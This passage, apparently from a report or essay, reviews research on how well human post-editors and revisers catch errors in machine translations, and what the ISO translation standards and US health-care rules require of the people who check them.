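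Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, applied the same idea to 13 neural systems translating English into Czech. The texts included news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Fifteen professionals post-edited the translations, and 17 others revised the results and rated each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). The researchers also included an existing human translation, and some untranslated English for the post-editors to translate from scratch.

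This time BLEU did not predict the severity of the remaining errors, nor did it reliably predict editing time. Drafts from one of the highest-scoring systems took 8.0 seconds a word to edit, compared with 5.1 for the lowest-scoring system and 6.0 for translating from scratch. Yet the slow system's drafts led to the best final translations, with an average error severity of 0.28 per sentence, compared with 0.61 for translations from scratch.

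Those figures partly reflect who did the editing. Only one post-editor worked on each system's version of a document, so one slow or careful person could noticeably change a system's average. Most of the systems also had similar BLEU scores, whereas Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had deliberately spread theirs out. Together, the experiments suggest that a much worse draft can leave more errors in the final text, but that small differences between good systems are hidden by differences between post-editors. A company that switches to a slightly better system may therefore not get better translations from the same post-editors.

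These experiments don't show whether haste causes missed errors, because none of them gave the same people different deadlines. Mihalache and Varela Salinas plausibly argue that pressure for speed leaves post-editors less able to examine both texts closely. But Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found no relation between how long a translator took and how many of their sentences failed. The slowest took more than twice as long per word as the fastest, and 14% of their sentences failed, compared with 18% for the fastest, which is not a significant difference. The Dutch freelancers also missed planted errors, though they had no deadline.

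### What experience adds

The Greek experiment in the previous section suggested that experienced translators correct a larger share of a draft's errors than novices. The results in Guerberof Arenas's *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-Editing* are more complicated. She had 24 professionals translate text for business software from English into Spanish. Some segments came with a statistical machine translation draft, some with no draft, and some with a draft from a translation memory, a database of earlier human translations. Each translation memory draft was the translation of a similar but not identical sentence. The translators did not know where each draft came from.

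Three reviewers marked the errors, and Guerberof Arenas grouped the translators by their answers to a questionnaire about their work. The table gives the estimated number of errors per person.

| Group | Machine draft (757 words) | Memory draft (618 words) | No draft (749 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most experienced (8 people) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Somewhat less experienced (8) | 8.1 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
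| Experienced translators with little or no post-editing (6) | 8.4 | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| Novices (2) | 11.1 | 16.0 | 24.7 |

Every group made more errors without a draft than with one, so these drafts prevented more errors than they caused, even though drafts can mislead people. The system was trained on the client's own translations, and evaluators had rated its output 4.5 out of 5, so a poorer draft might have helped less.

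The novices made significantly more errors than the others when they had no draft or a memory draft, but not when they had a machine draft. They often failed to check terms against the client's glossary and accepted the terms in the memory drafts. Some machine drafts needed no changes and already had the right terms, so skipping the check did less harm there. The novices' low error count in those segments therefore reflects the quality of the drafts more than their ability to check them. There were also only two novices, so the result could reflect their individual habits.

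Experience made no significant difference to speed, but it may affect how willing people are to rewrite. In a pilot by De Almeida and O'Brien with six professionals, cited by Guerberof Arenas, the most experienced were the fastest but made the most changes based on personal preference. In a study by Depraetere, ten trainees left clear sentences alone, as instructed, but also left errors that the instructions told them to correct. A client may save some editing time by asking experienced translators to change less, but instructions won't necessarily get trainees to notice more errors.

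### Guessing who wrote the draft

Post-editors usually know that a machine wrote the draft, which might help them find errors if it made them more suspicious. Li and Daems studied this with 16 master's students in China, who revised short English translations of a Chinese news text and a Chinese essay. Each student received a human translation of one text and a machine translation of the other, produced by the neural system DeepL, without being told which was which. The researchers had chosen and adjusted the translations so that each contained eight errors. The students guessed whether a person or a machine had written each translation, then corrected it.

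Li and Daems scored the results as

$$Q = \frac{C - I}{T}$$

where $C$ is the weight of the errors a student corrected, $I$ the weight of those the student introduced, and $T$ the weight of those in the draft. A critical error weighs two and a minor one weighs one. A score of 1 means that the student fixed everything and added no errors, while 0 means that any corrections and new errors cancelled out.

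| Translation | Average score | Students who thought a human wrote it | Students who thought a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, human | 0.12 | 0.20 (4 students) | 0.04 (4) |
| News, DeepL | 0.21 | 0.29 (1) | 0.20 (7) |
| Essay, human | 0.01 | 0.01 (8) | none |
| Essay, DeepL | 0.30 | 0.29 (2) | 0.30 (6) |

The students did better on news translations they believed were human and on the essay translation they believed was machine-made. Li and Daems suggest that the students distrusted human translators of news and machine translation of literary texts, and so checked those translations more critically. The numbers are too small to support much of this explanation. The 0.29 for DeepL's news text is one student's score, and the two scores for DeepL's essay are practically equal. The students' guesses split evenly, four to four, only for the human news translation. The students also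 formed their own beliefs about who or what had translated each text, so whatever helped a student guess correctly may also have helped that student revise.

The students' low scores are more striking than the differences between beliefs. On the human version of the essay, they introduced almost as much error as they removed. They were working into their second language, which may explain part of this.

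Daems and Macken ran a stronger test in 2020 by misleading professional translators about where a text came from. Li and Daems report that the translators changed and improved machine translations most when they thought they were revising a human's work. So knowing that a machine wrote the draft does not necessarily make a checker more thorough.

In the Czech experiment, the researchers also gave the revisers some unedited machine translations mixed in with post-edited ones, and told them that a text might be either. The revisers found the most severe errors in the unedited texts, averaging 0.83 per sentence, but changed relatively little. On a scale where 1 means identical, their versions scored 0.92 for similarity to the machine's, compared with 0.80 when post-editors corrected the same system's drafts. The revisers had instructions to fix only true errors, which may explain some of the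 difference. They may also have assumed that someone had already fixed most of the problems.

### When reviewers disagree about what is an error

Counts of missed errors depend on someone's judgment of what is an error. In Guerberof Arenas's *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer*, the three reviewers of the 24 Spanish translations agreed on whether a segment contained an error in 73% of 3,576 cases. Chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Each reviewer marked errors in about a fifth of the segments, and three people marking segments at random at those rates would agree about 53% of the time.

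Agreement looks much worse among the segments that at least one reviewer marked. Guerberof Arenas's totals imply that at most 28% of those were marked by all three. In one segment, a translator had put "is updated" into the Spanish future tense. One reviewer marked this as an accuracy error, while the other two did not mark it.

When translators worked without a draft, reviewers agreed fairly well on which of them had made few or many errors. On segments with drafts from machine translation or translation memory, the reviewers' agreement was weak or absent. Guerberof Arenas suggests that knowing the origin of each segment may have influenced the reviewers. Another possibility is that translators who start from the same draft produce similar texts, so reviewers have only small differences to rank them by.

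The reviewers agreed even less about over-editing. Guerberof Arenas asked them to mark unnecessary changes but not to count them as errors. Working from the same instructions, one reviewer marked 4 such changes, another 10 and the third 146. One reviewer's count is therefore a poor measure of how much a translator over-edited.

Researchers can avoid much of the disagreement over what counts as an error by planting errors themselves. If they remove the "not" from a translation of "do not", the draft is clearly wrong. But planted errors tend to be clear-cut, so they can't be used to measure how often post-editors miss the subtler distortions that reviewers disagree about.

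### Pointing to the likely errors

Highlighting likely errors is little help to someone who can't read the translation, but a translator can immediately compare the marked words with the source. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with 42 professionals. In the main experiment, 24 of them corrected Italian or Dutch neural translations of English social media posts and biomedical abstracts.

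A quarter of the translators saw no highlights. A second group saw highlights from software trained on errors that people had marked, and a third saw highlights from software based on how uncertain the translation system had been about each word. For the last group, the highlighted words were those that at least two out of three other professionals had changed when correcting the same draft, as a best case for what software might achieve.

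The researchers planted 13 critical errors, and translators who saw highlights edited 16–20% more of these errors than translators who didn't. Highlights did not consistently make translators faster, and overall quality scores barely differed. Translators left most of the highlighted text unchanged, even in the best-case group.

The Italian translators edited more with highlights, changing 12–16% of the text compared with 5% without them. The Dutch translators edited less, changing 9–11% with highlights compared with 14% without. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part, but each group had only three translators per language, so a few people's editing habits could also explain the difference.

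In the later Dutch experiment, each translator worked under every condition, so personal habits were less likely to distort the comparison. Some highlights came from error-detection software, and others marked where a language model had corrected the draft. In a further condition, translators could also see the model's correction and accept it with a click.

| Help | Planted critical errors fixed |
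|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Highlights from error-detection software | 90.6% |
| Highlights from a language model's corrections | 90.6% |
| Highlights with suggested corrections | 84.4% |

Each condition gave the translators 32 chances to fix a planted error, so the lower figure for suggestions could easily be chance. The gap between having highlights and having none is harder to dismiss, but these results flatter the software. It had missed five or six of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers highlighted those by hand. Suppose that translators fix 90.6% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others. If software highlights ten of the 16, they would fix about

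$$\frac{10}{16}\times 90.6\% + \frac{6}{16}\times 62.5\% \approx 80\%$$

of them. The true figure could be lower if people read unmarked sentences less carefully when they expect the software to point out the problems.

As in the Italian and Dutch study, neither speed nor overall quality improved significantly. Translators accepted about half of the suggested corrections. Some of the rest were matters of taste, so accepting every suggestion would have been over-editing.

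Most of the translators also misjudged what had helped them. Five of the eight said that the highlights made no difference to the errors they noticed, although they had fixed far more planted errors when the highlights were there. Seven said that the suggestions had helped. Translators can see when a suggestion is better than the draft, but nobody had shown them which errors they missed when they worked alone.

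## Whether revising and translating are the same skill

The Dutch freelancers could translate, but they still missed some of the planted errors. They may have worked carelessly, or checking may take something that translators don't automatically have. Researchers and the translation industry give three different answers to whether revising and translating are the same skill, and few studies have measured the same people at both tasks.

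### Three answers

The simplest answer is that a reviser does a translator's work on someone else's text. Translation companies that follow the ISO standard for translation services work on this assumption, since the standard requires a reviser to have everything a translator needs, plus experience in the field. Robert, Ureel and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptualizing translation revision competence*, note that this experience is then the only apparent difference in competence between the two. Félix do Carmo and Joss Moorkens similarly class post-editing as translation, because it has the same purpose and takes advanced reading and writing skills in two languages. These arguments concern what the work involves and don't rest on tests of how well anyone does it.

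Others think revision takes translation skill plus something more. Brian Mossop, who wrote the revision handbook, wants translators to switch from "retranslating" to "revising" and ask whether a sentence needs improving, not whether they could improve it. Alexander Künzli, who had revisers think aloud as they worked, recommends that revision courses concentrate on dealing with other people. By these standards, an excellent translator could be a bad reviser if they imposed their own wording on a colleague or could not say what was wrong with the original wording.

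The third answer is that revising is partly a separate skill, which good translators may lack. In *The speck in your brother's eye* (2009), Hansen investigated whether "the good translators" were "also the good revisers" through two long-term studies of students and professionals at Copenhagen Business School. Her conclusion was closer to the second answer. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, quotes her as saying that revision "seems to require additional skills, abilities and attitudes", or a higher level of some ordinary ones. The two additions in Hansen's model are fairness towards the translator and the ability to explain changes.

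If revising is just translating, the best translators should also be the best revisers, apart from luck and differences between texts. If revising also requires other skills, some good translators will revise badly, but nobody who translates badly will revise well. People who revise well but translate badly should exist only if the two skills are partly separate, and they would be the clearest examples of people checking translations they could not have made.

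### What the models have in common

One of the best-known models of translation skill, from the Barcelona research group PACTE, lists the knowledge and abilities that translating takes. The central one is strategic ability, which means planning the work and solving problems. The others are command of two languages, knowledge of the world, knowledge about translation, and the use of tools such as dictionaries. PACTE also includes mental qualities such as memory, attention and perseverance.

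Isabelle Robert, Aline Remael and Jim Ureel at the University of Antwerp based their model of revision on PACTE's model and two others. Lesznyák sorts its nine parts by how much they overlap with translation. Four are the same for revision and translation: command of the two languages, world knowledge, knowledge about translation and practised translation routines. Two overlap partly: research with tools and dealing with people. The other three belong only to revision: knowledge about revision, practised revision routines and a strategy for revising. That strategy includes choosing a procedure, detecting errors and making only necessary changes.

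*Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees* (Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, 2022) describes how Nitzke and Silvia Hansen-Schirra picture post-editing as a house. The foundation is translation skill, because Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra expect post-editors to be skilled translators. The pillars are handling errors, engineering machine translation systems and advising clients, and the roof consists of soft skills such as judging risk. Someone who mainly corrects drafts relies on the first pillar, which covers spotting, classifying and correcting errors.

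| What the person needs | Translation (PACTE) | Revision (Robert, Remael and Ureel) | Post-editing (Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages and world knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research skills | Yes | Yes, with some differences | Yes |
| Strategy | Solving translation problems | Detecting errors and changing only what is necessary | Spotting, classifying and correcting errors |
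| Dealing with others | Not a separate part | Working with the translator and others | Advising clients |
| Personal qualities | Memory, attention, perseverance | The same, plus fairness and tolerance | Resistance to stress, quick-wittedness |

We cannot tell from the models which skill depends on the other. Their designers usually started from an earlier model, so some of the parts the models share were simply carried over. The models also differ in which skill they treat as part of the other. The European Master's in Translation, a network of university courses, includes revision and post-editing within translation skill. Péter Iván Horváth's early model of revision has translation as one of its five parts, which the reviser needs when the draft has left something out.

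Anthony Pym's shorter definition of translation skill is more useful for separating the tasks. On this definition, a translator must be able to produce several possible translations and then choose one quickly and with justified confidence. A checker starts by judging a translation that already exists. If it isn't good enough, someone has to produce a better version, which may take a single word or a whole new sentence. Detecting an error and repairing it could therefore depend on translation skill to different degrees. Translators also have to detect errors when they reread their own drafts.

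### Eleven students and three tasks

Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2023), in *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees*, tested the same eleven master's students on all three tasks. The students, native Dutch speakers working into French, took the test as their final exam in June 2019. Each revised a published translation of a newspaper article to which the researchers had added 13 errors, post-edited a translation by DeepL's neural system that contained 16 of the system's own errors, and translated a third text from scratch. They had about four hours in total, with dictionaries and writing software but no internet access.

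The researchers scored the revised and post-edited texts in two ways. The correction score is the share of errors that a student fixed properly. The detection score also counts errors that the student changed but did not fix properly, because the researchers assumed that the student had noticed a problem.

| Average result | Revising the human translation | Post-editing DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| Correction score | 62.9% | 25.6% |
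| Detection score | 66.4% | 48.3% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 53 minutes |

Students fixed nearly every error they detected in the human translation, but only about half of those they detected in DeepL's. The gap between detection and correction was widest for DeepL's errors of meaning, of which they detected 55% and corrected 16%.

These results don't show that revising and post-editing are different skills, because the texts differed too. The planted errors were typical of Flemish students and included spelling and grammar mistakes, which DeepL had not made. All the students chose to revise first, and a teacher then reminded them that they still had two tasks to do. They may have rushed the post-editing, and those who spent longer on it did better.

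When Robert and colleagues calculated scores per hour, the difference in detection was no longer significant. They suggest that revision and post-editing share a core skill, which is detecting problems. But similar averages are poor evidence for that, because they don't show whether the same people do well at both tasks. A class can average 60% in both French and geometry even if the students who are good at one are bad at the other.

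The table shows the correlations between the students' scores, without adjusting for time. A value of 1 would mean that the students ranked in the same order on both measures, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and revision, correction | 0.55 | −0.07 to 0.86 |
| Translation and revision, detection | 0.71 | 0.19 to 0.92 |
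| Translation and post-editing, correction | 0.76 | 0.28 to 0.93 |
| Translation and post-editing, detection | 0.30 | −0.37 to 0.76 |
| Revision and post-editing, correction | 0.50 | −0.15 to 0.84 |
| Revision and post-editing, detection | 0.26 | −0.41 to 0.74 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation for a correlation $r$ among $n$ people:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

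The better translators tended to be better revisers and to correct more of DeepL's errors. Robert and colleagues found the first three correlations significant, but they tested only for positive correlations, which is an easier test to pass than one based on the intervals in the table.

Robert and colleagues found no significant correlation between revision and post-editing, and took this as a sign that the two are different competences. With eleven people, this is very weak evidence. The interval for detection runs from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one, so the result is compatible with almost any relationship. A study would need about 29 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for one of 0.3. Robert and colleagues call their own results more indicative than confirmatory.

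Short tests also make correlations look weaker than they are. If the true correlation between two skills is $r$, the expected correlation between the test scores is

$$r\sqrt{k_1 k_2}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the reliabilities of the tests, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for no chance at all. Suppose both tests had a reliability of 0.5, which is possible with one short text and about 15 errors. Two identical skills would then produce a correlation of only 0.5, the same as the one between the students' correction scores.

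Robert and colleagues suspect that translation skill mainly helps people solve problems they have already detected. That fits the post-editing results, where translation scores correlated more strongly with correction than with detection, but not the revision results, where they correlated more strongly with detection. When scores were calculated per hour, the correlations between translation and revision fell to 0.07 for correction and 0.16 for detection, while the correlation between translation and correcting DeepL's output rose to 0.82.

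Robert and colleagues' 2022 paper on the same exam gives a better hint that noticing and repairing are separate. They scored each text in seven ways, for instance by subtracting errors that the student had introduced or by giving serious errors more weight. All seven revision scores correlated significantly with one another. In post-editing, the detection score correlated significantly with only three of the other six, and with none of them when scores were calculated per hour. These post-editing scores come from the same people working on the same text, so differences between texts cannot explain the missing correlations. The detection score also includes every corrected error, which should have pushed the correlations up. But a student who changed a word only for style may have hit an error by accident, and the score would count that as detection.

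### Strong translators, weak revisers

For *Fókuszban a kompetenciák* ("Focus on competences"), Sulyok (2026) also had the same people do all three tasks, this time from English into Hungarian. The nine participants were three first-year master's students, three second-year students and three working translators. With no time limit, they translated one text, revised a human translation of another and post-edited DeepL's translation of a third. Sulyok counted one point for each minor error and five for each major error, the usual MQM weights. Before the participants made any changes, the human translation had 169 error points and DeepL's had 104.

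Revising reduced the total by 24% to 92%, depending on the person, and post-editing reduced it by 6% to 62%. Eight of the nine people did better at revising than at post-editing, as the Antwerp students had. The exception was a working translator whose revision was unusually poor.

The first-year students made the most errors when translating, but no group stood out in revision. Sulyok concludes that the three skills do not develop in parallel and that a strong translator can be a weak reviser, although one participant was strong at everything. She writes that nobody had shown before this study that a good reviser is necessarily a good translator.

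A sample of nine people is too small to show how common such mismatches are. Each person also revised only one text, so someone who found its subject difficult would look like a bad reviser. Sulyok suspects this may have happened to the working translator. Using several texts per task would help to distinguish weak revisers from people who found the subject of one text difficult.

Some participants also added errors. Five of the nine revised texts had more minor errors of meaning than the draft, which had four, and one of them had nine.

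### Restraint and explanation

If revision takes extra skills, a revision course should improve them. Robert and colleagues tested this in 2018 for one such skill, restraint. Twelve master's students took a 13-week course in revision and editing, while nine others did not. Before and after the course, both groups revised translated press releases containing 25 planted errors.

The course did not reduce the number of unnecessary changes, but it made students less certain about the changes they said they would make. In a questionnaire, students saw single sentences and said whether they would make a particular change, such as replacing the Dutch for "automobile" with the word for "car". Before the course, both groups chose "certainly" or "certainly not" about 60% of the time. Afterwards, the students who had taken the course did so 31% of the time, compared with 58% for the others.

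The course made students more cautious about judging a change without context, but there is no sign that it changed how they revised. However, the revision test was a poor way to measure whether students had learned to avoid unnecessary changes. They had 35 minutes, a limit based on a speed suggested for professionals, to find 25 real errors. They made few unnecessary changes even before the course, perhaps because they had no time for more.

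The evidence on explaining changes is harder to interpret. In the 2019 exam, students had to say what kind of problem each change addressed, and the number of correct explanations correlated at 0.84 with the correction score for revision. Robert and colleagues think that putting a problem into words may help revisers find errors. But a student who corrects more errors also has more changes to explain, so the two numbers would rise together anyway. Pilot studies such as *Conceptualising translation revision competence* (Robert, Rigouts Terryn and colleagues, 2017) suggest that training affects how people look things up. Students with revision training used the same search tools as other translation students, but more often and more rigorously, and they did more searches to justify their changes.

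### Professionals who had never post-edited

Aranberri (2017), in *What Do Professional Translators Do when Post-Editing for the First Time?*, studied ten professional translators with 3 to 30 years' experience, none of whom had post-edited before. In a seven-week workshop in 2015, they corrected Basque translations of Spanish texts, most from a rule-based system and some from Google's statistical one. Aranberri analysed 220 segments edited by nine of the translators.

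Aranberri classed 432 of the translators' changes as necessary and 76 as matters of preference, such as replacing a correct word with a synonym. They rewrote about a fifth of the segments so heavily that she did not count individual changes. After editing, 41 segments still contained errors. The best translator left errors in 3% of segments, and two others left them in 40%.

Many of the remaining errors came from correcting a sentence piece by piece. In a sentence about alternatives that allow girls and boys to play together, one translator rewrote much of the Basque but kept the draft's auxiliary verb *duten*. Basque auxiliaries also mark the people who are allowed to do something, so the sentence needed *dieten*. Someone translating the sentence from scratch might have chosen the right form without thinking about it.

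Aranberri argues that a good translator is not automatically a good post-editor, and cites an earlier test by Offersgaard and colleagues. In that test, translators who specialised in Microsoft documentation post-edited the same kind of text, and the results failed the quality check. Aranberri's own figures are weaker evidence because she counted errors only in the post-edited segments. The same translators may have left just as many errors when they translated from scratch.

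The drafts were also poor enough to change the task. Aranberri calls the work "patchwork" because the translators picked out usable pieces and wrote the rest of the sentence around them, which involves a lot of translating. According to Sulyok, Szlávik argues that post-editing resembles translation when the draft is bad and revision when it is good. If so, as machine translation has improved, post-editing has come to depend less on writing sentences and more on noticing errors, and studies of older systems may overstate how much translation skill a post-editor needs now.

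### Whether a checker must be able to translate

Most good revisers are translators, and in a survey by Sulyok, Hungarian translators mostly said that revising and post-editing both require translation skill. This doesn't show that nobody else could do the work, because companies choose revisers from among translators, partly to follow the standards. Sulyok notes that few professionals take only revision jobs. Nearly everyone in the Antwerp, Hungarian and Basque studies was also a translator or training to be one, so any good checkers in those studies were almost bound to be translators.

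Testing only similar people can also hide a real connection between the two skills, because small differences and luck then have more influence on who comes top. The eleven Antwerp students were all close to finishing the same degree and were supposed to have advanced French. Bilinguals in general vary much more, and among them the ability to translate and the ability to check might be far more closely related.

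Where the two do go together, both may depend on something else, such as knowledge of the languages. Suppose language knowledge has a correlation of 0.8 with translation scores and 0.8 with checking scores, and there is no other link between them. The correlation between translating and checking would then be

$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

which is well within the range that Robert and colleagues found. Better language knowledge would improve both, but practice in translating would do nothing for checking. Robert and colleagues did not measure their students' French, so they could not separate these possibilities.

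Lesznyák did test language knowledge, among students at the start of their training. In a group of 13 who post-edited, those with better scores on an English reading test left fewer errors (a correlation of −0.72), and a grammar test gave nearly the same result. Students who knew more about the text's subject, bilingualism, also left fewer errors (−0.52). In a separate group who translated from scratch, none of the tests predicted the total number of errors. Reading ability may matter more for checking than for translating, but a strong correlation in one small group and a weak one in another could easily be due to chance. Lesznyák also compared several tests with several types of error, which makes chance findings more likely. Translators with better grammar scores made more terminology errors, for example, which was probably a chance finding.

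Researchers could settle the question by studying people who know both languages well and have learned to check translations but not to make them, but there are hardly any such people. Hansen asked whether it would help to train revisers separately, alongside translators, but the revision course in Antwerp was an option within a translation degree. Even among Temizöz's engineers, most had to translate something at work.

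A researcher could create such a group by dividing bilinguals at random and having half practise translation for a semester while the other half practise finding and explaining errors. Both halves would then check several drafts and translate several texts. If the people trained to check found as many errors as the others but translated worse, that would show they did not need the translation practice to check. The test should score detection separately from repair, because someone who can tell that "after" is wrong in the tablet leaflet can leave the new wording to a translator.

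## What standards and law require of the checker

For twenty years, the translation industry's voluntary standards have required checkers to be able to translate, although researchers have not settled whether checkers need this ability. Since 2024, US health-care law has also required a qualified translator to check some machine translations.

### A second person who could have made the translation

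In 2006 the European Committee for Standardization published EN 15038, a translation services standard that required someone other than the translator to revise every translation. ISO 17100, the international standard that replaced it in 2015, has the same rule. Companies must meet all of the standard's requirements to be certified, and they use certification to show clients that they follow a recognised process.

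If a certified company translated the French tablet leaflet, the translator would first check their own English. A reviser would then compare the English with the French. If the client had ordered a review, a subject specialist would read only the English. A proofreader might check it before printing, and the project manager would then confirm that the job met the agreed specifications.

For translators, ISO (2015) lists six competences. They must be able to translate, know both languages and the conventions of the type of text, do research, understand both cultures, use the technical tools, and understand the subject well enough to reproduce it in the right style and terminology. The company also needs documents showing that the translator has one of the following:

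- a degree in translation
- a degree in another field and two years of full-time professional experience in translating
- five years of full-time professional experience in translating

A reviser needs all six competences, one of these qualifications, and experience of translating or revising in the subject. The clause does not require training in revision or a test of how many errors the person finds. Someone with a chemistry degree who had revised chemical patents for ten years but had never translated for a living would not qualify, because the second and third qualifications count only experience of translating.

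The standard separates finding an error from correcting it. Its definition of a correction mentions errors "reported by a reviser", so the reviser can point out the wrong "after" and leave the new wording to the translator. But a reviser who only reports errors needs the same qualifications as one who rewrites sentences.

The committee has had trouble deciding which degrees should count. The 2015 text had a note accepting degrees in linguistic or language studies if the course included translation training. SIST (2016), the Slovenian standards body, circulated a final draft that would have deleted that note and two others. ISO (2017) instead published an amendment that named linguistics and language studies, alongside translation, in the requirement itself.

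### What a subject specialist may do

ISO 17100 requires reviewers to be specialists in the subject, with a relevant qualification, experience or both, but they do not have to be translators. It defines review as a "monolingual examination" of the translation, so a pharmacist who knows no French could review an English leaflet translated from French but could not tell whether it matched the source.

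A pharmacist who reads French well could make that comparison, but the standard has no separate role for a bilingual subject specialist without a translation qualification. The company could employ the pharmacist as a reviewer, who would be free to look at the French, but a qualified reviser would still have to compare the texts.

### The rules for post-editors

ISO 18587, published in 2017, covers full post-editing of machine translation by people. A separate standard, ISO 17100, does not cover post-edited machine translation. In the introduction to ISO 18587, ISO argues that translators are needed because no machine translation system produces output equal to human translation, so the final quality depends on translators and their competence in post-editing.

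That argument is weaker now than when it was made, but checking can be justified without it. ISO 17100 also requires revision of translations made by qualified translators, whose work the 2017 standard took as its benchmark. If a machine's draft is as good as a translator's, it still needs the same check. This doesn't settle whether the checker has to be a translator.

The 2017 standard has separate clauses on post-editors' competences (5.1), qualifications (5.2) and professionalism (5.3). According to *ISO 18587*, a guide for translation companies, post-editors need the same qualifications as translators, except that the two years of experience required of people with degrees in other fields can be in translation or post-editing.

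| | Reviser (ISO 17100) | Reviewer (ISO 17100) | Post-editor (ISO 18587, 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts they work with | Source and translation | Translation | Source, machine draft and final version |
| Must be able to translate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qualification | Translation degree, or another degree and two years of translating, or five years of translating | Subject qualification, experience or both | Much the same as for a reviser, but post-editing experience can count |
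| Knowledge of the subject | Experience of translating or revising in it | Specialist | Same competence as a translator |

Counting post-editing experience gives people who have never translated professionally a narrow way to qualify. A biologist who corrected machine drafts for two years at an uncertified company would then have the experience required to work for a certified one. The biologist would still need the competences listed in clause 5.1, but the company could judge those without requiring a career in translation. Someone with the same degree who had spent those two years revising human translations would not qualify as a reviser under ISO 17100. It is hard to see why the two kinds of experience should be treated differently.

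The annexes on post-editor training and light post-editing are informative, which in an ISO standard means they offer guidance but impose no requirements. A company must document that its post-editors are qualified as translators, but it can ignore the annex on training them to post-edit. The requirements cover only full post-editing, so companies are free to choose who does light post-editing. That is a significant gap for a text such as the tablet leaflet, where a light post-editor may leave clumsy sentences but the dose must still be right.

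The standards also differ on whether a second person must check the translation. ISO 17100 requires revision as a separate step, but the 2017 post-editing standard has no such step between the post-editor's tasks and the project manager's final verification. The project manager confirms that the job meets the specifications and may not know either language. If the post-editor misses "after", nobody else has to compare the English with the French.

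Which standard applies can depend on how the translator receives the machine's draft. According to a note in ISO 17100, translators who accept a machine's suggestion inside their translation software are not post-editing. The same English sentence would therefore require a reviser if it appeared as a suggestion in a translation job, but not if it was part of a machine-translated file, even though an error in it would be just as easy to miss.

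### The new editions

ISO lists the 2017 post-editing standard as "to be revised". Crossley reports in *ISO 18587*, an article for the Association of Translation Companies (ATC), a trade body, that a formal review in 2022 did not produce a majority for revision. The national experts who wanted to update the standard started anyway in October 2023, because companies were using machine translation much more. They hoped to publish a new edition in October 2026.

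Comments on a second committee draft of the new edition closed in March 2026, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), opened the next draft to public comment from 11 September to 11 November. The 2017 edition therefore remains the published standard.

The new draft covers "non-human translation output", a term that includes text from language models. Crossley had reported that the group wanted this change but that ISO's rules did not allow a revision to change a standard's title and scope. The 2026 draft still has the new title. An outline of its contents lists annexes on generative AI, large language models, automatic post-editing and quality estimation.

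The 2017 edition also covers only "full, human post-editing", while the draft open for comment on the *BS ISO 18587* page of BSI, the British standards body, covers "human post-editing". If the published edition keeps the draft's wording, its requirements for post-editors could extend to light post-editing, although the draft still puts its guidance on light post-editing in an informative annex.

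The draft keeps separate clauses on post-editors' qualifications and competences, adds one on continuing professional development, and sets qualifications for project managers. It drops the separate annex on post-editor training. According to Crossley, the revised standard reinforces the position that only qualified post-editors should do this work. Language models have therefore changed the name of the draft's subject more than its requirements for the people who check the output.

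A clause on revision, placed between post-editing and final verification, is the addition most likely to catch missed errors. Crossley explains that the group matched the structure to ISO 17100 because the process and quality should be similar whether a person or a machine produces the first draft. If the clause also requires a second person, as ISO 17100 does, a machine-translated leaflet would get the same bilingual revision as a human translation, but post-editing would lose much of the price advantage that leads clients to choose it.

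ISO 17100 is also under revision, but at an earlier stage. ISO lists a second edition as a registered project for which a working group has prepared a draft. ATC (2026) reported in May that both standards were changing to reflect AI and mixed ways of working.

In *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, Balbo says several basic questions are open, including whether post-editing should count as revision or as an unrevised first translation. If it counts as revision, the machine is in effect the translator and the post-editor is the reviser, so one person is enough. If it counts as translation, a second person has to check the post-editor's work. The evidence on missed errors favours treating it as translation, since even experienced translators leave critical errors in the drafts they correct.

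Some people in the industry want to merge the two standards, because translators now mix their own sentences with suggestions from translation memories and machines. A merged standard could base the amount of checking on the text and its risks, regardless of whether a sentence began as a suggestion or as a complete draft.

### A legal duty in American health care

A company can ignore an ISO standard if its clients don't ask for certification, but an American hospital that receives federal money must comply with Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination in health programmes, and the rules under it require reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a new version of these rules that also covers machine translation.

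Under 45 CFR 92.201, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of the following cases:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The tablet leaflet clearly meets the second condition. The emergency department instructions that mentioned "breakthrough seizures" and a "clonazepam bridge" would meet the third as well. A notice about a hospital car park might meet none of them, so the hospital could probably publish the machine translation without review.

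This is narrower than ISO 17100, which requires a reviser for every translation within its scope. But the conditions leave room for judgment. Almost any medical text is technical to some degree, and someone at the hospital has to decide whether accuracy is "essential" before a translator gets involved.

Under the rule, a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both English and the other language. They must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, and must follow generally accepted ethical principles for translators, including confidentiality. The rule does not require a degree, a certificate or a minimum number of years of experience.

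A nurse who grew up speaking French at home could therefore meet the definition, but would probably not qualify under ISO 17100. Hospital approval to speak French with patients would not be enough, because the rule's separate category for qualified bilingual staff concerns spoken communication, while a translator has to show skill in writing and translating.

The legal test still requires a checker to be able to translate. A nurse who reliably noticed errors but wrote poor French would not meet it, even if someone else could make the corrections. A doctor who knew no Chinese and relied on back-translation would also fail, even if back-translation revealed most of the dangerous errors in discharge instructions.

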